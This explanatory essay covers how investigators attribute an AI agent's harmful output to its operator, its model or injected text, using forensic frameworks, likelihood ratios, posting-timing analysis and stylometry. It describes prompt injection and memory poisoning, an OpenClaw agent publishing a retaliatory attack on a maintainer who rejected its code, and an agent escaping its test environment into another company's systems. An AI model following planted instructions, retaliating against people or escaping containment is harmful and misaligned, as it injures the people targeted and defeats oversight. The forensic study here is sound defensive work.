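# Attributing an AI agent's harmful output to its operator, its model or injected text

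## What it means to say where an agent's words came from

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can send messages, publish, make payments and edit files as well as write text. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, and the provider is the company that trains or serves the model. When an agent defames a customer, leaks a file or pays the wrong account, the possible causes to investigate are usually the operator's instructions, the model itself, and text that an outsider planted where the agent would read it.

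Researchers posed a version of this problem before AI agents were common. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed a branch of digital forensics for failures in AI systems. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) asked whether and why an AI system caused an incident, and wanted investigators to tie the event to the AI, its owner or its creator. Its typical case was a machine that somebody had altered to do harm, such as a delivery drone reprogrammed to drop its parcel on a person. It left out attacks through the inputs of an unaltered system, which are one of the main possible causes of harmful output from today's agents. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) put the question in its current form by asking what the agent did, as distinct from what its user requested, knew or intended.

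### What the model receives

At each step of the loop, the agent's software assembles a text and sends it to the model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Everything the model receives at one step is its context window.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run themselves and connect to their mail and messaging accounts, documents this assembly unusually fully. OpenClaw's *Context* lists the parts: a system prompt (the standing instructions), the conversation so far, tool calls and their results, attachments, summaries that replace older conversation, and wrappers from the provider that the user cannot see. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software rebuilds the system prompt for every run and inserts plain text files from the agent's workspace. One file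 holds the agent's persona, another notes about the user, and a third a long-term summary of what the agent should remember. In a sample readout, these files supply 23,901 of the system prompt's 38,412 characters.

An operator may have written the persona file by hand, while the agent may have compiled much of the memory file from earlier conversations. Both files reach the model in the same block. The software also shortens long files, by default to 12,000 characters each, so a file an investigator finds on disk may be longer than the version the model received.

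Software then turns the separate messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and inserts special markers to show where each speaker begins. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and the code to run them, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that the model only continues this sequence. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

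Developers also intend the markers to set authority, so that system text outranks user text and the model treats tool results as information rather than instructions. But the separation is weak, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from the marker around it.

Prompt injection exploits a language model's lack of a built-in division between instructions and data. A third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls this the indirect form of the attack and gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Database programmers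 can keep commands and data apart with the right kind of query, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem for language models.

### A false accusation, and three questions about it

In an invented example, a firm runs a mail assistant on a provider's hosted model. The system prompt tells the assistant to be blunt with customers who pay late. While working through the inbox, the assistant opens an email in which a stranger has planted an instruction to accuse late payers of fraud. The assistant then writes to several customers and falsely accuses them of fraud.

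The model almost certainly composed the sentence, because the operator's line contains nothing about fraud and the stranger's email contains an instruction rather than a finished letter. The model would also have chosen the words, one token at a time, if the operator had ordered the accusation outright or if nobody had asked for it. Proof that a model wrote the message therefore does not show whether the accusation originated with the operator, the stranger or the model. The model does not compose the message when it copies dictated text or when a person types under the agent's name.

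The question of where an agent's words came from combines three questions. The first is who or what composed the message. The second is what caused it, meaning which part of the input or which property of the model made the difference between this message and a harmless one. The third is who has to answer for the harm, which the law may settle on grounds other than cause. Baggili and Behzadan's list of forensic questions already separates some of these, with different entries for the events that led to a failure, whether anyone acted maliciously, and which party is responsible.

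*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses a confusingly similar name, "agent attribution", for the related task of finding the operator who deployed the agent behind an observed act. In practice, this means finding the provider account that made the model calls. Doing so would lead an accused customer to the firm, but it would not show whether the firm's prompt, the model or the stranger's email produced the accusation. The paper itself distinguishes malicious operators from benign ones whose agent misread its goal, ran with a bad configuration or was redirected by outside content.

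### The competing explanations

The operator may have ordered the accusation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. It also notes that a task may reach an agent from another agent, in which case the investigator has to follow the chain of delegation back to a person.

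The operator may also have configured the agent in a way that made the accusation likely without instructing the agent to make it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, where operators' files shape the topics and tone of an agent's posts. Some operators direct their agents closely and others give them wide latitude, so a hostile post there may not reflect any intent of the agent's own. Configuration can also have effects its author did not foresee. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report that in May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok required a specific response on one political topic, and Grok began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

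A third possibility is that the model produced the harmful output unprompted. In that case, nothing in the context window called for an accusation of fraud, and the explanation lies in training. Ezell and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. Sabotaged training data also belongs here from the firm's point of view, since the firm sees only a model that misbehaves. But there may be no attacker, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, tell investigators to keep open the hypothesis that a faithfully functioning model produced a harmful output by itself.

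The stranger's email suggests that injected text caused the accusation. Such attacks have worked before, as when testers used instructions in an email to extract sensitive user information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. But finding a planted instruction does not prove that it had any effect. Models ignore many such instructions, and an assistant told to be blunt might have made the accusation anyway.

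The injection may also have happened weeks earlier. Suppose the assistant read an email containing planted text and saved a version of that text to memory. A later run would load the entry as part of the agent's own notes, and the original email would not be in the context window. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of memory poisoning in a system of three agents with a shared document store. They took 64 violations that they knew a planted entry had caused and applied three existing methods for diagnosing failures from logs. One method attributed all 64 violations to the model, another was right in half of the cases, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time.

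Ahad and colleagues also argue formally that for any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced identical logs. The argument covers session logs and examination of the model, but not a record of who wrote each memory entry or a rerun without the suspect entry. Their planted documents also imitated legitimate company policy, so the result of 64 out of 64 comes from a deliberately hard case and is weak evidence about everyday incidents. Operators who mistake the source of an output may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), or blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool was decisive.

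A human may have posed as the agent. Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent on the site, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that humans drove most of the posts that made the site famous. Among accounts with enough posts to analyze, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, based on how regularly they posted. The second figure includes agents that a person prompted to post, so it is not a count of impostors. At the invented firm, anyone with the mailbox password could pose as the agent.

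Finally, several of these may be true at once. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes in the system's design, its surroundings and the agent's handling of the task. In their example, weak input filtering and a malicious web page both contribute to an agent sending private data to a third party after a prompt injection. In the mail case, the planted instruction may have worked only because the bluntness line made a harsh letter seem routine. If removing either one would have prevented the accusation, it makes no sense to single out one as the real cause, but the firm can still ask which is easier to fix.

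### Weighing the explanations

One of the sub-questions that Schneider and Breitinger set for investigators was how likely a suspect AI system is to have made the observed decisions, compared with other models. Forensic statistics has a standard measure of this form, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if a rival explanation is true. The rule for using it is short:

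odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator of the false accusation starts with a 20% probability that injection caused it, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then finds in the logs that the assistant opened the stranger's email shortly before it wrote to the customers. If this sequence appears in 60% of such incidents caused by injection and 6% of those with other causes, it is ten times as likely under injection, and the odds rise to 10 to 4. The probability of injection is now 10 in 14, or about 71%, so an investigator who blames the email still has more than a one in four chance of being wrong.

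A ratio of ten multiplies the starting odds by ten, so it gives odds of ten to one only if the starting odds were even. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence would give only 10 to 99, or about 9%. A further piece of evidence with a ratio of ten would turn odds of 10 to 4 into 100 to 4, or about 96%, but only if it were independent of the log entry. An explanation that the agent generates after reading its own log is not independent, so multiplying the two ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

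The strength of evidence also depends on which explanations are being compared. An odd phrase that appears in both the planted email and the accusation heavily favours injection over the operator's configuration. But it does little to separate a fresh injection from a poisoned memory, since an earlier copy of the same email could have left the phrase in memory. Some evidence that sounds impressive has a likelihood ratio close to one. A finding that a machine wrote the accusation is about equally probable whether the operator, the model, the email or the memory prompted it, so it counts only against the human impostor.

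### Who can see what

Such comparisons are limited by what an investigator can inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment's prompts, logs, document stores and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. In practice, investigators often have a mix of these materials. Schneider and Breitinger, writing earlier, used the terms differently, with "white box" meaning access to source code and "grey box" meaning a compiled model whose use of resources such as memory an investigator can observe.

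Applied to the mail assistant, the three levels look like this.

| Investigator | Typical evidence | What it could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm (grey-box) | System prompt, inbox, memory files, logs of tool calls | The bluntness line was in force; the assistant read the stranger's email before writing to customers; the accusation does or does not recur in a rerun without that email | Whether training left the model prone to such accusations |
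| The provider (white-box) | Weights, training data, records of calls to its service | Whether the model alleges fraud under a neutral prompt; whether training data or a recent update accounts for it | Who sent the email; what the firm's software changed before each call; which messages left the mailbox |
| An outside regulator (black-box) | Messages that customers received, their dates, and anything the firm or provider discloses | The accusations went out; the assistant may still make similar ones under test | Whether the model, the prompt or an unseen email was the cause |

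Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a comparable invented case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm shows, with medium confidence, that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator has low confidence. It works with a stand-in model, can demonstrate a pattern of harm but not its cause, and learns that the provider has already updated the original model.

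These grades are judgements about a hypothetical, and they suit cases where the fault lay in training. If an email caused the harmful output, the firm's logs are more useful evidence than the model's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that methods for looking inside a large model are often approximate and hard for outsiders to repeat. A provider that uses them is also examining its own product. The exact text of the context window is among the first evidence to disappear unless somebody has logged it.

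The provider and the victim may each hold only part of the record. Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and began to reconstruct the agent's actions. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had led to those actions. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

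## Public traces: timing, accounts and formatting

An investigator with no access to an agent's machine or provider can still study when the agent's accounts acted, where they posted, and small formatting habits in their posts. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, used such public traces to investigate an agent that had published an attack on him.

### The attack

Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed change to its code, on GitHub. The change swapped one function for a faster equivalent, and the agent reported a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI agent. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts on the case, that matplotlib's maintainers want every contribution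 to have a human behind it who understands the code. In the next post, he adds that he had written up this task as practice for newcomers.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. It called the decision prejudice, attributed it to insecurity, and accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a smaller speed-up from him. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted that comment at the time.

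According to a second post on the agent's site, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the whole sequence took two hours. The post lists the commands the agent used to search Shambaugh's contributions, publish the attack and comment on GitHub. It also records minor errors, such as a link with the wrong ending that the agent had to delete and repost. Such errors are typical of software working through a command line, although a person writing in the agent's name could have invented them. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

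### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked his readers for statistics on the agent's GitHub activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect the data. Shambaugh found a continuous block of activity from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The block lasted 59 hours and included the pull request, the attack (8 hours in) and the apology.

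Nobody works for 59 hours without a break, so software must have carried out much of this activity. This is good evidence that an agent was involved, but poor evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because an operator could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at the eighth hour without leaving a gap in the record. A long unbroken run is about as probable with such an instruction as without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The speed of the attack has the same limitation. Two hours is very little time for a person to research a stranger and write two posts of about a thousand words each, but it is plenty if the person asks an agent to do it.

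*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes ways to use open sources to detect loss of control over AI, suggests looking for a "hybrid tempo" in human-directed activity, in which the operator issues a command, waits for the result and issues the next. That might expose close supervision, but a single message in the middle of a three-day run would hardly alter the tempo.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can sometimes reveal when an operator sleeps. He gave the result little weight. Much of what the agent did was a response to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected the waking hours of GitHub users in the United States.

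### The operator's account and the persona file

The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Its operator then anonymously offered an explanation, which Shambaugh reproduces in part. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture. As a result, no single provider could have given an investigator a complete record of the model calls.

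According to the operator, the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, blog frequently about the work, and set up its own scheduled tasks for checking GitHub. The operator's day-to-day messages were short, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the negative reaction. As Shambaugh reproduces the denial, one line reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context plainly calls for "did not".

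The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions are to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. The agent is also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else is "fair game". The file doesn't mention Shambaugh, matplotlib or retaliation, and it contains none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

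The file ends by inviting the agent to revise it, so even a genuine copy does not show who wrote the combative lines. Shambaugh thought misspellings such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" sounded human, while other lines resembled AI writing. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and about free speech had entered the file. A dated edit history would have helped separate the operator's configuration from the agent's changes, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

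A smaller clue is that the operator's post used curly apostrophes (Unicode U+2019), while the agent's posts used straight ones (U+0027). Many word processors turn straight apostrophes into curly ones automatically, so Shambaugh inferred that the operator had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. The statement also had spelling errors and a more wandering style than the agent's posts. These differences suggest that the statement and the attack came from different writing processes, which is modest evidence against a human having typed both. But apostrophes are easy to change with search-and-replace, and if the agent wrote the attack, it would have had straight apostrophes whether or not the operator had ordered it.

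### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without the operator's instruction, review or approval. Besides the timing and the style, he cited the agent's routine use of the same blog and GitHub accounts, and a persona file that seemed to explain its conduct. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which makes trolling less likely. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggested to Shambaugh that no operator was present. Within the 75%, he left open whether the operator had written a combative persona file or the agent had made the file combative through its own edits. He thought the most likely explanation was somewhere between the two.

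Shambaugh put the chance at 20% that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it. The operator was anonymous, could have invented both the story and the persona file, and had been able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. Excitement about OpenClaw gave the operator a motive to stage an autonomous outburst. The operator's six days of silence did not suggest remorse, and the apology was grudging. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no link to the operator.

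He assigned the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human posed as an agent or composed the post by hand in a chat session. In support, he cited the novelty of the attack and Li's study of Moltbook, which he read as finding that humans posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of activity there. He misread Li's figure, which is a share of accounts and includes prompted agents as well as impostors.

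These are one person's judgements, and he was the injured party. He also committed himself early, writing in his first post that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this", before he had any activity data or any word from the operator. To his credit, he sets out evidence against his preferred explanation. He also says openly that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to his wider argument about easy, untraceable harassment, so he had little need to get the split between 75% and 20% right.

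The operator's statement, the persona file and the agent's posts are less independent than they look, because they all came through channels that the operator controlled. The agent's site had its own copy of the persona file, which matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could publish to that site too. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to post a unique key on one of its accounts. This check can prove that someone controls an account, but it can't show what the operator had privately told the agent.

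The denial is weak evidence. Suppose 95% of operators who had not ordered such an attack would deny ordering it, and 80% of those who had would too. A denial would then be only about 1.2 times as likely from an innocent operator as from a guilty one. The private messages would have been much stronger evidence, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

The prior probability that the agent acted on its own is also open to dispute. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but warned that it was "trivial to prompt your bot" into doing it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who ran their own OpenClaw agents were surprised by how rarely the agents took the initiative. The agents kept asking their operators for instructions even when told to act autonomously, though technical faults may have been partly responsible. Rathbun's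 operator described the same habit and reported replying, "you respond, dont ask me." If Rathbun told its operator about the closed pull request before writing the attack, the operator's reply would be the most useful single piece of evidence in the case.

The list omits prompt injection. Shambaugh mentions, on the operator's word, that the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on and absorbed material there. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory report that found injection attempts in 2.6% of Moltbook content. A planted instruction could have entered the agent's memory or persona file there, days before the attack, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. This scenario would still fit Shambaugh's definition of autonomous operation, since the operator would have neither ordered nor approved the post. His 75% is therefore best read as the probability that the operator did not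 direct the attack. It does not show how much the operator's configuration, the model and any injected text each contributed.

Later accounts have been less careful. *No One to Blame* (2026), an academic paper on AI accountability, states that the agent wrote the attack "autonomously", but also that neither the operator nor observers could determine why.

### Regular intervals on Moltbook

Shambaugh had only one agent and one attack to examine, and had to judge the timing by eye. Li tried to measure timing across a whole platform, Moltbook. Agents that run on OpenClaw can wake on a schedule, known as a heartbeat, and Moltbook instructed them to check the site at most once every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat would post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent prompted by a person would post at irregular times. Li used only the times of posts and ignored comments,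 because even an unattended agent can reply to a mention at any moment.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours between posts. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation about 0.35 hours, so the CoV is 0.09. A second agent leaves gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.7 hours and the CoV is 1.17. Gaps between events that occur at random at a steady average rate have a CoV of about 1.

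Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts, or 17.6%, had made the five posts the method required. Li sorted these accounts as follows:

| CoV | Li's class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
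| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li called the two lowest classes autonomous and the two highest human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, to the accounts that first posted about them. Three of the six themes began with irregular accounts, and none began with a clearly regular one.

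Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and so could not calculate its error rate. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional or task-like content and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent, showed no significant association with timing. The main validation came from a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were directing the irregular accounts and had returned quickly.

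One problem with this explanation is that every agent needed a person to restore its access, so an early return shows that the operator was attentive, but not necessarily that they dictated posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous in the four days from the restart, and says this is because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed first. The two percentages cover different periods and could both be right, but the two explanations contradict each other. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and warns that errors may remain.

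The shutdown may also have distorted the measure itself. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except while the site was down, it might have fifty intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be 1.16, which would put it in the irregular class. Li describes discarding intervals shorter than one second but does not mention discarding the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, any agent that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular, and the gap alone would account for part of the 87.7%. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) handled the problem more cautiously. It reports a 41.7-hour gap in its own Moltbook data and looks for a four-hour rhythm only within the longest unbroken stretch.

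Timing was more persuasive when Li used it to link accounts to each other. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment that close together across 877 posts, so the accounts were probably under some common control. It is less clear whether one person ran all four, because their comments were more varied than Li expected from a single operator.

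### Machines that post irregularly

In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) accepts that a steady rhythm is good evidence of automation, since no person is likely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But Lewis rejects the reverse inference, from an irregular rhythm to a human poster: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An agent may wake off schedule because somebody mentions it or because software retries a request the site refused. It may miss a turn because a laptop shuts down or the owner's credit with the provider runs out. It may also check the site on time and post nothing.

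Other studies of Moltbook support the objection. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data and classed 99 as irregular. But the median interval between their actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one, which the paper describes as a clear sign of automation. The analysis included comments and used a CoV threshold of 0.7 for irregularity, so it does not show that 99% of Li's irregular accounts were automated, but it does show that automated accounts can easily have a high CoV. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), all 20 of the most active agents favoured certain hours of the day, and several kept to windows of two to six hours. An agent would show that pattern if a human prompted it in the evening, or if it ran unattended on a computer that its owner switched on in the evening.

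The best way to check inferences from timing is to study an agent whose schedule is known. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set their own agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. An unbroken schedule would have given each agent 504 sessions, but each completed about 400. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand after the computer ran short of resources or a service limited the agents' requests, and they sometimes changed the frequency of visits to keep the totals on target. An outsider who saw the resulting gaps and bursts might well have inferred that a person was choosing when the agents spoke, though the researchers were only keeping them running.

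Lewis looks at very short intervals between comments. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second. No person can type or paste at that speed, so software must have submitted them. But a person can tell a program to produce a batch of comments and send them together, and the timestamps would look the same.

### Scheduled runs and their causes

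A steady posting rhythm, where it survives, can help distinguish posts triggered by a timer from posts that a person prompted on the spot. But the trigger for a run may not be the cause of the harm. An operator can write an order to retaliate into the persona file on Monday and be asleep when the agent obeys it on Wednesday. Operators can also schedule the prompts themselves, as Li concedes. The researchers who ran agents every 20 minutes did this. They began each visit with a short directive they had written beforehand and varied it between groups, so agents on the same timetable were working under different orders.

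Injected text doesn't necessarily change an agent's timing either. An agent can run on schedule, read a page that contains a planted instruction, and publish the result at its usual time. A stranger can also make an agent's timing irregular by mentioning it, since the mention may trigger a run between scheduled ones. Li interprets irregular timing as a sign of human influence, but in that case the human would be an outsider, not the operator.

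OpenClaw stores conversations and a timestamped history of scheduled runs on the operator's machine. Gruber and Hilgert use this history to flag activity that no user request immediately preceded. Together, the two records could show whether Rathbun's operator sent the agent a message between the closing of the pull request and the attack. The operator released the persona file but neither record.

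## Writing style: identifying the model, the prompt or a human author

When an operator withholds an agent's records, investigators usually still have the text the agent published. They can use stylometry to infer who or what wrote it from measurable habits of style. Linguists developed stylometry for human writers, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes its two assumptions, that each person uses language distinctively and that these habits are stable enough across texts to allow comparison. With agents, stylometry can help identify the model that composed a message, the system prompt behind it, or a person who typed some of the words.

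### How stylometry works

The analyst first turns each text into numbers. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) counted individual words and short runs of characters, giving more weight to those that were frequent in one text and rare in the others. They added 29 measures of style, including average word and sentence length, how often each of 13 punctuation marks appeared per 100 words, and the share of function words such as "the" and "of".

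A classifier learns from texts of known origin which features go with which source. Given a new text, it adds up the weighted features for each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. If the list of candidates is closed, the classifier has to pick one of them even when the true source is missing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on five models, leaving out Grok, and gave it text that Grok had written. It labelled 82.8% of the texts as ChatGPT's. An open-set method has no fixed list, or tests only whether two texts share a source.

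Finally, the analyst tests the classifier on texts it has not seen. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, the classifier may learn to recognize the topic instead of the writer. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) avoided this by putting all the models' answers to a question in the same set.

### Models and prompts in conversation

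White and colleagues generated 240,000 transcripts from six models and 40 system prompts, about 1,000 for each combination of model and prompt. Twenty of the prompts describe a manner, such as professional, warm, concise or Socratic. The other twenty are cut, paraphrased or summarised versions of five of these. A "detective" agent held ordinary conversations with each target on 70 topics, such as cancelling a gym membership. It avoided trick questions because a person watching the target might notice them.

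The classifier identified the model from a few turns of conversation with 98% accuracy. It even separated GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of one OpenAI model, 95% of the time. But there were only six candidates, most of them small. The other four were Llama-3.1-8B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. An investigator in late 2026 would have dozens of newer models to consider.

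System prompts were harder to identify. The classifier distinguished between two prompts with 91.4% accuracy on average, but its accuracy fell to about 63% when it had to choose among many. It could tell a prompt from its summary almost perfectly, but scored below 80% when the second prompt was a paraphrase of the first or kept only its first and last sentences. Most of these prompts set a tone that affects every reply, which probably makes them easier to detect than a typical operator's edit. If the firm in the invented mail case added one line about accusing late payers, the line might have no detectable effect on letters to anyone else.

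Operators also change prompts too often for anyone to collect 1,000 labelled conversations for each version. White and colleagues therefore trained a second system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five new ones. In the test, the agents being compared always used the same model, so the system could distinguish them only by the effects of their prompts.

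AUC is the probability that a test scores a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system's AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations, 0.83 with five conversations per agent and 0.94 with fifty. At one setting, it correctly linked 37% of single pairs from the same agent and wrongly linked 9.5% of pairs from different agents. A reported match was therefore about four times as likely if the agents were the same, which would raise a 50% chance that they were the same to roughly 80%. With fifty conversations per agent, a match was about ten times as likely. An appendix gives better figures that are inconsistent with these, 46% and 96% at false positive rates near 5%.

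In one of two tests that used conversations from real deployments, the detective agent held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public assistants. Even after the researchers removed the airlines' names, randomised destinations and flight details, and dropped the first turn, the AUC was 0.87 for single pairs and 0.93 when they combined many comparisons. The assistants may have differed in model, prompt and company scripts, so this test does not show which of these the system detected.

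The other test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96 on the raw text, but scammers often reuse whole messages. Without the repeats, it fell to 0.81, although the paper's introduction gives 0.87. The labels record only which account sent the messages, and some of the scammers may have been people typing.

When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every reply, the method's AUC fell by 0.10, but combining ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. Short texts lowered the AUC more. In one set of tests, it was 0.87 with three of the agent's turns and 0.69 with only the first. A customer who receives one false accusation is closer to the single-turn case, and cannot go back and interview the agent as it was at the time.

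### Identifying current models

Sun and colleagues had already separated larger commercial models. Their classifier, trained on 10,000 texts from each model, distinguished ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy. It still reached 88.9% when they shuffled the words, so the models differ largely in which words they prefer. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrased text and 58.1% on summaries, but those classifiers had also trained on rewritten text. Among four sizes of one Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

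Modarres and colleagues ran a harder test, with eight models and about 800 questions. Their classifier identified the model behind 81% of the original answers, and 56% after another model had paraphrased the text and the formatting, capitals and punctuation had been removed. Guessing would have scored 12.5%. With only 50 words of this altered text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%. Accuracy also varied by task, from 95% for arguments and advice to 39% for syntheses of source material and 36% for rewritten texts. Many agents mainly summarise documents and redraft emails, so the high scores may not apply to them.

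The code that agents write also has a style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a piece of code. In the MJ Rathbun case, the rejected pull request might have been as useful a sample as the attack, although a short edit to existing code shows little of a model's style.

Without special training, the newest models can often identify the developer of the model that wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five of them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked which model had written each, without listing candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight developers'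 models. It rarely named the exact model, and for models released in 2026 it did so once in 1,792 texts.

Fable 5.2 and the two next-best models wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think these models may have learned Claude's habits by training on its outputs. Sun and colleagues had seen the same effect in an experiment. After they trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. If an operator runs Kimi on a private server, an investigator who mistakes its text for Claude's may ask Anthropic for records that don't exist.

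The explanations given with these verdicts mention small habits, such as GPT's curly quotation marks, Gemini's mix of curly and straight ones, and the spaces Claude puts around dashes. An operator can change all of these with one instruction. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that this kind of attribution is sensitive to the system prompt and to the settings that control how a model picks its words. Desai and colleagues asked for ordinary articles and stories, so their scores do not show how well the method works on an agent with a persona file as strong as Rathbun's.

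### When the same model writes under every explanation

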